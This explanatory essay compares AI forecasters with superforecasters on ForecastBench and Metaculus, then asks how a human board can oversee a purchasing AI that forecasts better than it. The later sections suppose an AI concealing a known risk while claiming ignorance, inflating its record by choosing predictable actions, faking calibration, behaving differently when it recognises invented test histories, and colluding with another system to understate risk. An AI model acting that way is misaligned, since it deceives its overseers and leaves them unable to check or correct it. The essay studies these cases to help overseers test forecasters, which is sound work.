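In a live contest, forecasters submit their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so an AI can't have learned the answers in training. Two organisations have regularly compared AI systems with skilled people in this way since 2024. Their questions cover wars, elections, sport and the weather as well as economies.

### How ForecastBench works

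The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software writes half of them from data series such as interest rates, share prices and counts of armed clashes. One of these might ask whether a share price will be higher in a month. The other half come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. One asked whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

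Forecasters can see the platform's recent price for each market question, so they start with an estimate that other people have already made. For example, if a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 36 cents, the price implies a chance of about 36 per cent.

ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8 and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50, and perfect forecasting scores 100. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9 per cent to every outcome that happened would score 68.9.

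### Likely parity in July 2026

The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi against the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a modest real difference could easily produce similar values. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI,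 and warns that they may shift as more questions resolve.

On market questions alone, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for data questions only. The institute considers these early rankings robust, but some earlier ones did not last. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one of them still did in April.

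### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus puts the same questions to AI systems, which it calls bots, and to professional forecasters it selects for their track records. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions. Metaculus combined their forecasts into one team forecast and did the same with the forecasts of ten bots that had done best on other questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

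On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 50 per cent and the bots 40, the bots score 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six contests:

| Contest | Bots' average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
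|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the spring score is equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome a 49.4 per cent chance when the professionals gave it 50. A year earlier, it was equivalent to 41 per cent. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so either team might be the better one. If results continued to vary as much from question to question, Metaculus would need about 830 questions for a gap of 1.25 points to be statistically significant.

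Individual professionals still did well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. Four did in summer.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times. His bot finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

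The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with professionals, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters and winning in such a large field usually takes luck as well as skill. It also rewards forecasters for how long their forecasts are close to the truth, which probably helps a bot that can check the news at any hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published by Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

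### A human score from 2024

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although experiments have shown that forecasters are more accurate in teams. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a forecaster's warning that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these objections, but they are reasonable.

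The comparison can also be unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) complained that it compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This complaint doesn't apply to Cassi, which combines several models.

To compare forecasts of different questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, which was 0.0173 better than the market's 0.1003. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions.

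These margins are comparable only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. AI systems have begun trading on prediction markets, and if they have made prices more accurate since 2024, Cassi faced the harder task. The small sample of 57 questions is a bigger problem. The institute announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 and was still gathering them when Harford wrote. That round should allow a much fairer comparison if the people and the AI systems answer the same questions.

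### Copying the market

A system can do well on market questions by repeating the market price in its prompt. ForecastBench's team, quoted by Good Judgment, found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculates that a forecaster who always copied the market price would have an index of 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even the models given the price would have done better to submit it unchanged.

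Dominus also tested 527 entries separately. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The calculation uses the market price ten days after the one forecasters saw, although Dominus describes it as using the price they saw. The later price is more accurate, so the test was stricter than Dominus's description implies. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to passing. Dominus gives Cassi's result extra weight because the institute had singled it out beforehand, but the institute did so because Cassi was already doing well on market questions, so the later test was not independent.

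Vaticinus Research (2026) examined 25 rounds in a self-published preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, and found that larger language models added no more information beyond the market price than smaller ones did. Superforecasters added far more, but the evidence for that comes from a single round.

Using market prices is a sensible way to forecast, and the superforecasters used them too. But nobody trades contracts on whether a particular foundry will close, so a system that depended on prices would lack its best source if a purchasing board asked it to forecast a closure.

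### Economic questions

Few contests report economic questions separately, but interest rates are an exception. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions as well as the market does, but no better. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times back-test of an AI's forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep later information from the AI. In its explanations for two of the meetings, the AI cited market-based estimates as an important source, so its tie with the market is not surprising.

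Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave the rate cut that followed a 100 per cent chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90. At 92 per cent, the market's Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.0064, against zero for the superforecasters. A wrong forecast made with complete certainty would score 1, about 156 times the 0.0064 they gained here, so only a long record could show that this confidence was justified.

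Metaculus's numerical questions include some economic ones, such as the average American petrol price in April and the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, the bots scored 3.47 on numerical questions, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice ones. This suggests that bots may be relatively good at forecasting quantities, but only 27 questions were numerical, and not all of those were about economies.

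None of these results covers conditional forecasts about economies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) draws partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. It says that about a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AI had probably improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters.

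Even a correct answer to an "if" question may not show what an action would cause. If manufacturers usually drop suppliers when their industry is already shrinking, a forecaster could correctly say that foundries fail more often after a supplier is dropped, even if dropping the supplier harms none of them. The institute is studying this difference with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

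### Profits from betting

Traders have made some of the most striking claims for AI forecasting. A co-founder of Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. In September, the Hindustan Times reported that another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio.

Traders who lose money rarely publicise it. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes nearly sixteen doublings. If a million gamblers each repeatedly staked everything on a fair coin, about fifteen would win sixteen times in a row. A record of thousands of small, independent bets would be much harder to explain by luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) accepts similar claims from company founders, including one who says his firm has beaten the stock market by 25 per cent, but concedes that this last result could be luck.

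Profits also depend on the size of the bets. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, ran a contest in which 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. It calculates that 68 per cent of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own stated probabilities.

A skilled trader's profit shows that some market prices were detectably wrong. It doesn't show how much error remains in the trader's forecasts, since a poor price is easy to beat. A fall in profits wouldn't show that forecasts had got worse, either. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) quotes Preseen's other founder, who expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If he is right, they will compete away one another's profits even as their forecasts improve.

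### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. At the time, Metaculus's bots were still far behind its professional forecasters. The bots have since almost caught up, but the prediction would be wrong only if AI moved clearly ahead, and neither the contests against professionals nor ForecastBench shows such a lead.

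The contests also mix geopolitics with other subjects. The institute's examples of ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, so Cassi's higher rank on those questions is not clear evidence against the prediction. A fair test would need to put hundreds of geopolitical questions to AI systems and teams of trained people at the same time.

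Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has more support than their reason for it, which is that people are already near the limit. If AI systems stop improving at about the human level, it might be because of that limit, or because the systems rely on prices that people set. *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by a writer who said in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but who now thinks AI systems are close to them and still have room to improve.

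### What the scores imply about the floor

The gap between 69 and 100 on ForecastBench's index does not show how much forecasts could improve, because some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. Suppose half the questions in a test were coin tosses, and the best possible forecaster could answer the other half with certainty. That forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.125, or about 65 on the index, so someone who scored 64 would have almost no room to improve.

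The index can also change when the forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their margin over the market stayed the same. ForecastBench subtracts that margin from the average difficulty of all its market questions, then converts the result to the index, and newer questions had raised the average by 37 per cent.

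There is some evidence that superforecasters have not yet reached the lowest possible error. AI agents are now about as accurate as they are, yet Telling the Future describes agents that can't read some web pages and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. If the agents match superforecasters despite these faults, correcting the faults should make them more accurate. The Metaculus results also suggest that forecasts could improve. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The two teams often gave different probabilities, which suggests, as with the Czech economists and the random forest, that at least one had reducible error. None of this shows how large the possible improvement is.

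The Hindustan Times suggests that continued progress in AI may reveal how much of the future is truly unknowable. If systems with different designs and good data stopped improving at the same accuracy for several years, that would suggest they were near the limit of what can be predicted. But systems that all started from the same market prices could level off together well short of that limit.

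## How much more an AI could know than its overseers

The error floor limits how accurate an AI's forecasts can be, but the AI's lead over its overseer also depends on how far the overseer's error is above that floor. If a purchasing board knows little about foundries, an AI could know far more than the board and still be unable to predict which foundries will close.

### Identical records, different prospects

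The table shows invented mean squared errors for an AI and the board that oversees it.

| | Floor | AI's error | Board's error | AI's lead now | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both near the floor | 90 | 92 | 100 | 8 | 10 |
| AI near it, board far above | 20 | 22 | 100 | 78 | 80 |
| Both far above the floor | 20 | 92 | 100 | 8 | 80 |

When both the AI and the board are near the floor, the AI typically misses by 9.6 and the board by 10, so the board can reasonably check the AI's forecasts against its own. When only the AI is near the floor, it typically misses by 4.7. If the two then disagree, the AI is usually closer to the truth, so the board learns little by comparing the forecasts.

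The board sees errors of 92 and 100 whether both are near the floor or far above it, but if both are far above it, a better model could increase the lead tenfold. A small lead today is therefore weak evidence that the lead will stay small. For example, five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). The forecasters of 1980 were therefore all well above the floor, even if their records were similar.

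Overseers also differ in skill. Sotala notes that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters in the same tournament were 100 days ahead. On ForecastBench, the typical superforecaster has an index of 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, and an ordinary person has an index of 62.8, equivalent to about 0.138. If those figures are comparable, at least 30 per cent of the ordinary person's error was reducible. The best AI systems already match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so they probably predict such questions better than an overseer of ordinary skill, even if the best people are close to the lowest achievable error.

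Sotala also retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about Poland's change from socialism to a market economy. A professor predicted the effects fairly accurately by thinking through how inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate would affect one another. Less skilled experts could name only two of these factors and mostly followed their political leanings. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it illustrates how much people can differ in their ability to make a conditional forecast about an economy.

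Even a small lead can be valuable if the AI can use it often. For example, an AI that is right 52 per cent of the time about whether a price will rise or fall is barely better than a coin toss on any single prediction. But after 10,000 independent bets of equal size at even odds, it would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of having lost money overall.

### Plans that only the AI knows

An AI that acts in an economy knows its own plans, but its overseer may not. Suppose an AI decides how much a manufacturer orders from a foundry. The variance of the foundry's sales next quarter is 100, of which 36 comes from those orders and 64 from events nobody can foresee. Once the AI has decided the orders, its forecast of the foundry's sales can have a mean squared error of 64, compared with 100 for an overseer who knows nothing of the plan. The AI doesn't need special intelligence to have this advantage,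 and the overseer can remove it by making the AI state its orders in advance and keep to them.

The AI won't know all of its future actions either. If it plans to buy from whichever supplier is cheapest each month, it doesn't yet know which suppliers will get its orders. If the board can veto its proposals, it also has to predict the board's decisions. Even an honestly stated plan may not be carried out as described. Klein's professor was wrong about Poland partly because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had said it would.

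An AI can also choose actions whose results are easy to predict. Suppose its forecasts of what a contract will cost have a mean squared error of 10 for fixed-price contracts and 100 for contracts tied to the price of metal. If it signs nine fixed-price contracts for every metal-linked one, its overall mean squared error will be 19. If the board chose equal numbers of each, it would be 55. The AI's record on contracts it has chosen itself therefore overstates how well it could answer questions chosen by the board.

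The fixed-price contracts may well be good for the manufacturer, but they leave metal prices as uncertain as before and pass the risk to the foundry, which must deliver at the agreed price whatever it pays for metal. An AI could make its own results more predictable this way while making a distant firm more likely to fail.

### Making people easier to predict

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures how much a firm's algorithms can change people's behaviour. The measure is the largest average change in people's data that any action available to the firm at a given moment would cause. Suppose the strictest delivery rule an AI could set would make 10 of its 100 suppliers hold 30 more days of stock and would not affect the other 90. If no other action would change average stocks more, the AI's performative power over the suppliers' stocks is 3 days.

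Their main example is a video platform, which could reward people for making similar videos every time to make each video's audience easier to predict. They prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people in this way, beyond what it gains by learning from existing data. That power is greatest for a monopoly that can treat each person differently. Competition and outside options reduce it, and in their model two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring it to zero.

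Hardt and colleagues study digital platforms, but their reasoning probably applies to supply chains too. If so, a purchasing AI would have the most power over suppliers with no other large customer. It could predict those suppliers best because it could largely decide what they did, and it could also ruin them most easily.

### Correcting errors as they appear

The pinball calculation, in which tiny errors made a ball's path unpredictable after a dozen bounces, assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch. Critics have replied that it therefore doesn't show how well a player could do. Good players can keep a ball in play for days, because they only need to predict its path until it next touches a flipper. The critics add that a system which magnifies small errors also magnifies small corrections. A pendulum balanced upside down falls at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if a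 motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, without any measurement of which way the pendulum is leaning.

The critics conclude that speed, accurate prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. Take the chaotic economy from the earlier example, in which errors double every quarter and a forecaster can measure growth to within 0.25 percentage points. A forecaster who only watches will be a full point out after two quarters. Now let someone measure how far growth is from its target and push it back by that amount at regular intervals. If each push works at once and there are no new shocks, growth will never be further from the target than this:

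| Time between corrections | Largest deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.26 |
| One quarter | 0.5 |
| One year | 4 |

By making corrections every week or quarter, the controller can keep growth near its target indefinitely, even if it can't predict growth a year ahead. An AI that acts faster than people could therefore achieve much more than we would expect from its forecasts alone.

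In this example, control stops helping if a push takes a year to work, as a change in interest rates can. The error of 0.25 will have grown to 4 points by then, so the controller still has to forecast a year ahead. The controller must also be able to push by as much as 0.75 points each quarter, because the deviation of 0.5 may look 0.25 larger than it is. A central bank might manage that, but one manufacturer's purchasing system could not. The system can closely control the manufacturer's own orders, stocks and payments, but it has much less control over what happens to firms several steps away.

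### When short forecasts are enough

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction: The long and the short of it*, examine a similar trade-off for someone who adapts to changing conditions without influencing them. In every period, the decision-maker pays a cost for being badly adapted to current conditions and another for changing position. Both costs rise with the square of the distance, so one large change costs more than several small ones. The best new position is a weighted average:

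new position = aX + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …, where bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ

X is the present position and μₜ is the forecast of the best position t periods from now. α is the cost of adjustment, β measures how much the next period counts relative to this one, and a depends on α and β. Millner and Heyen consider an α of 3 fairly high. With that value and a β of 0.95, the decision-maker puts 58 per cent of the weight on the present position, 19 per cent on the forecast for the current period and 11 per cent on the forecast for the next. The forecast for ten periods ahead gets about 0.05 per cent.

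Millner and Heyen imagined a decision-maker dividing a fixed total amount of forecast precision among horizons. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to those beyond ten, even when adjustment was costly. Their approach takes into account that the decision-maker will receive newer forecasts as a distant event approaches. When each forecast is valued separately, long-range forecasts often look more useful, because the distant future is more uncertain and an early warning allows a gradual change.

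This result seems to help overseers as much as AIs. A board that can easily reverse a decision doesn't need to match the AI's forecasts for the following year, because it can change the decision when problems appear. But a board that meets once a month adjusts more slowly than an AI that can change its orders every hour, and some decisions can't be reversed. The AEA gives the example of farmers, who must choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them later. Similarly, a board that has dismissed a foundry's workers and sold its furnaces can't reopen it just by reversing the decision.

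Millner and Heyen say their model is less suited to large organisations whose actions strongly affect the conditions they face. The model supports the claim that adapting can replace long-range forecasting, but it doesn't show how well an AI could control an economy.

### People who see the controller coming

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argue that the control theory engineers use is the wrong tool for economic planning because people, unlike natural systems, try to work out what planners will do next. They say this is true even when the planner knows exactly what each policy will do.

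One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice, so the government will do it. People foresee this and build. The government ends up with the houses and the cost of the defences, even though it made the best decision at every stage. It could have avoided this with a law against building there. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize calls this a time consistency problem.

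A purchasing AI could face the same problem. It might announce that it will never rescue a failing supplier, but if the supplier makes an essential part, a rescue will be cheaper than stopping production. Suppliers who realise this can keep smaller reserves, and more of them will then need rescuing. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem, which comes from suppliers correctly expecting the AI to do whatever is best at the time.

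A binding commitment could solve this problem. Kydland and Prescott suggest that changes to policy rules could take effect only after a two-year delay. If an AI had to follow a published rule that it couldn't quickly change, suppliers would have less reason to count on a rescue. The board would also know more about what the AI was going to do, which would reduce the AI's advantage from knowing its own plans.

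### Foresight that nobody has

An AI that knows no more than its overseers could still be dangerous if it overestimates how much it can foresee. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that varied a tax credit to keep investment and output steady. Its economists estimated how firms invested, then calculated the best policy assuming firms would keep investing that way. The firms adapted to the new policy, so the economists repeatedly re-estimated their behaviour and changed the policy.

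In one simulation, the economy became steadier for the first two rounds. After the third, results got worse, and the eventual policy was clearly inferior to leaving the tax credit alone. In another, the swings grew larger with every round. Most simulations settled down, but in each of those Kydland and Prescott found another simple rule that worked better. An AI that understood how firms would adapt could avoid the economists' mistake. But an overseer who saw only the first two rounds of the first simulation would have had good reason to give the policy more freedom, even though it was about to start doing harm.

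An AI that overestimates the accuracy of its forecasts can run out of stock far more often than it expects. Suppose it believes that its forecasts of monthly demand have a typical error of 5 per cent, and it keeps spare stock equal to 10 per cent of demand. If it is right and the errors follow a bell curve, the stock will run out in about one month in 44. If the typical error is really 10 per cent, the stock will run out in about one month in six.

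The harm can spread if many firms use the same AI. Independent errors mostly cancel in a total. But if 1,000 firms rely on the same forecast and it is 10 per cent too low, the total is also 10 per cent too low, and they all run short in the same month. Neither the AI nor any single firm's overseer would necessarily predict this, since each firm's risk looks unchanged.

Overseers may also want certainty so much that they use forecasts they have no reason to trust. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, when some of his colleagues had to predict the weather a month ahead. They found that their forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop. As Arrow remembered it, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

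Too much faith in an AI's foresight can also lead to unfair suspicion. Suppose an AI honestly gives each of 500 proposals a 2 per cent chance of closing a firm. About ten will. If the board thinks the AI can foresee everything, it will conclude that the AI hid ten closures and may replace an accurate forecaster with a worse one.

### "This effect cannot be predicted"

Suppose that 30 of every 100 foundries close within a year of losing a large contract. The board asks whether such a loss would close one particular foundry, and the AI replies that no one can predict this any better than by giving a 30% chance. That could be true, perhaps because no obtainable fact distinguishes the foundries that will close from the others, and this one's owner hasn't yet thought about whether she would carry on.

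The board would get the same answer if the AI had not looked hard enough or had hidden what it found. Perhaps records of late payments would have divided the foundries into a third with a 60 per cent risk and two thirds with 15 per cent, but the AI never checked them. Or it may have checked, put this foundry's risk at 60 per cent, and kept quiet because it wanted the board to approve the change.

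To judge the AI's answer, the board needs some idea of the lowest Brier score anyone could expect to achieve. Always answering 30 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, and using the payment records would lower it to 0.165. If the board has good evidence that 0.165 is achievable, it can reject the claim that nobody could do better than 0.21, but it still won't know whether the AI was careless or dishonest. A pattern over many cases might help. If the AI ignores the payment records for every foundry, about 30 per cent of those it calls unpredictable will close. If it gives useful forecasts for the safe foundries and claims ignorance only about the risky ones, that figure will be about 60 per cent.

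One forecaster, human or AI, who reliably beats a supposed floor on forecast error would refute it, but no number of failures can confirm it. The AI's own estimate of the floor doesn't settle the matter either, because an AI that wants to hide a risk has a reason to overstate the floor. This problem is most serious when the AI's error is near the floor and the board's is far above it, because the board is then least likely to notice what the AI has left out.

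The board doesn't always need to know why the AI gave that answer. It could let the AI cut the foundry's orders by a tenth each month, and tell it to stop if the foundry starts paying its own suppliers late. The manufacturer would save less than if it switched at once, and the precaution would work only if the foundry showed signs of trouble while there was still time to help it.

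## Testing a forecaster who knows more than the tester

A purchasing board that knows less about foundries than its AI can't judge the AI's reasoning, but it can compare the AI's forecasts with what happens. A common test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its forecast probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

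Calibration is a weak test. In the earlier example of foundries that lose a large contract, a forecaster who gives every foundry a 30 per cent chance of closing is calibrated, and so is one who uses records of late payments to tell the 60 per cent risks from the 15 per cent ones. The board would learn much more from the second forecaster, but both pass. *Predictions as statements and decisions* therefore treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient. It adds a requirement called resolution, which roughly means that forecasts must also be right on average among cases that share an observable feature. The forecaster who always answers 30 per cent fails this test for late payers, because 60 per cent of them close. But the board can apply the test only if it knows that late payment is worth checking.

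### Calibrated without any knowledge

A forecaster who states the average every time must know the average. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing even the average.

The randomness is essential because, as *U-Calibration* (2023) points out, an opponent who knows a forecaster's deterministic rule can always make the outcome contradict the forecast.

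To see how random choice helps, suppose that foundries have closed more than 40 per cent of the time after forecasts of 40 per cent, and less than 50 per cent of the time after forecasts of 50 per cent. For the next foundry, the forecaster secretly tosses a weighted coin to choose between 40 and 50. If the foundry closes, a forecast of 50 improves the forecaster's record and a forecast of 40 worsens it. If the foundry survives, the reverse is true. The forecaster needs only its own past record to choose odds that make the expected improvement and the expected damage nearly cancel in either case. The total error then grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks.

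Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the average error can in general shrink no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts, so making a hundred times as many forecasts cuts it to a tenth at best. If the forecaster may name two nearby probabilities, and the tester counts whichever is closer to the outcome, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/T without randomness. A board that accepted answers such as "30 to 32 per cent" would make calibration even easier to fake.

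### Why a stricter test does not help

The board cannot find a better test than calibration if the test has to meet two reasonable conditions, as Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. The test must give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and it must be very likely to pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. If such a test passes this forecaster with a probability of at least 95 per cent, someone who knows nothing can also pass it with at least that probability, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

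The board must pass every true expert, so it can't fail forecasts just for being vague. If it failed everyone who said 30 per cent for every foundry, it would also fail a true expert in a world where nothing distinguishes the foundries that will close from the rest. The board can't tell whether it is in such a world because it can't observe the error floor.

Sandroni's proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. A minimax theorem then implies that, even without seeing nature's choice, the forecaster has some strategy of choosing forecasts at random that passes whatever nature does. The theorem is similar to the one behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution for Holmes and Moriarty.

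*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) considers a tester who offers experts a contract. Suppose the tester pays 1 for forecasts and charges a penalty of 10 if they fail a test that true experts fail 5 per cent of the time. An expert expects to gain 1 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.5 and accepts. The tester hopes that an impostor would fail 95 per cent of the time, expect to lose 8.5, and refuse. But if an impostor can pass as often as an expert, even the most pessimistic impostor will accept.

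The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test in advance, has unlimited computing power and has no rival. It also assumes that the tester has ruled out no possible pattern of outcomes and sees forecasts only for situations that actually arise. Olszewski and Sandroni show that choosing the test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds of each test. They add that no single strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every such test, so a board that revealed nothing about how it would choose its test might keep some protection.

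A board could also rule out some patterns in the outcomes. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that works if the order of the outcomes carries no information. This condition might roughly hold for similar foundries in the same year, but not for an economy moving into recession.

### Forecasts for events that never happened

A tester can learn more by asking what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that these tests must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet.

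Their 2009 paper constructs such a test. Before any outcome occurs, the expert hands over a complete theory, which gives the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. The tester has a fixed list of infinite sequences. For each theory, the tester groups together all sequences that begin the same way as one on the list, requiring matches long enough that the theory gives the whole group almost no probability. The theory fails if the actual outcomes fall in that group, so a true theory almost never fails. But because the list is the same for every theory, an impostor who draws theories at random always risks outcomes on which nearly all of them fail.

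Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an ignorant expert can fail their test, not that failure is likely. In another paper, *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), they prove that if the expert may propose any theory, a strategic expert can avoid being discredited for any number of periods fixed in advance, whatever the test. If the board planned to judge its AI after 1,000 proposals, an ignorant AI could get through all 1,000 without being discredited.

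No human expert could write down a forecast for every possible history, but an AI's overseer could freeze a copy of the system and run it on any number of invented histories. The resulting forecasts would give the overseer the extra information these tests need, provided the AI didn't recognise the histories as invented and answer differently.

### Comparing two forecasters

An overseer with two AI systems can also compare them with each other. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) consider periods in which one expert gives a 40 per cent chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30 per cent. Unemployment can't rise in both 40 and 30 per cent of those periods, so if the two keep disagreeing this way, at least one must be miscalibrated. Their cross-calibration test checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the experts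 give. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run whatever the others do. An ignorant expert tested alongside one who knows them will fail, unless the true probabilities fall in a set that is small in a technical sense.

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a test based on likelihoods. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, and favours the one with the larger product. Suppose one AI gives every foundry a 30 per cent chance of closing, while its rival correctly gives late payers 60 per cent and the others 15 per cent. Each time a late payer closes, the ratio of the rival's product to the first AI's doubles (60/30). Each time a late payer survives, the ratio is multiplied by 40/70, or about 0.57. After about 44 foundries, counting both kinds, the rival will typically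 be ahead by 100 to 1.

Forecasts of rare harms take far longer to test. If one AI gives each proposal a 2 per cent chance of closing a firm and its rival correctly gives 3 per cent, the board will typically need about 2,100 proposals to reach the same odds.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that their test identifies the informed expert to any desired confidence within a fixed number of forecasts, without needing forecasts about histories that never happened. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) later showed that a test closely related to the likelihood ratio is essentially the only one that satisfies three natural conditions.

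A rival makes such a difference because they can show that more was knowable. The board can't fail a lone forecaster who says 30 per cent for every foundry, because every foundry's chance may really be 30 per cent. A rival who uses the payment records shows that the chances differ between foundries.

Comparing forecasters therefore also helps against an AI that knows a foundry's risk but claims that nobody could know it. Most of this theory is about ignorant forecasters who pretend to know, but an overseer of a superintelligence should worry at least as much about an informed forecaster that pretends to be ignorant. Such an AI can pass a calibration test by deliberately stating the average risk for every foundry, but comparison with an informed and honest rival would expose it within a few dozen foundries.

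The board needs at least one system that is both informed and honest, and it may not have one. If both systems are ignorant, the likelihood test picks the one that did less badly. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that two ignorant experts can't both pass, except on a small set of sequences. But it fails some true experts, and it assumes that the experts don't coordinate their random choices, since they could otherwise "act as one" and both pass.

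AI systems could coordinate more easily than people. Two copies of the same model that use the same random numbers give identical forecasts, so the board in effect has one forecaster. Systems from different companies may share errors if they learned from the same data. If that data omits late payments, both may say 30 per cent for every foundry, and the board will have no disagreement to examine. And if both systems benefit when the manufacturer switches suppliers, both may understate the risk.

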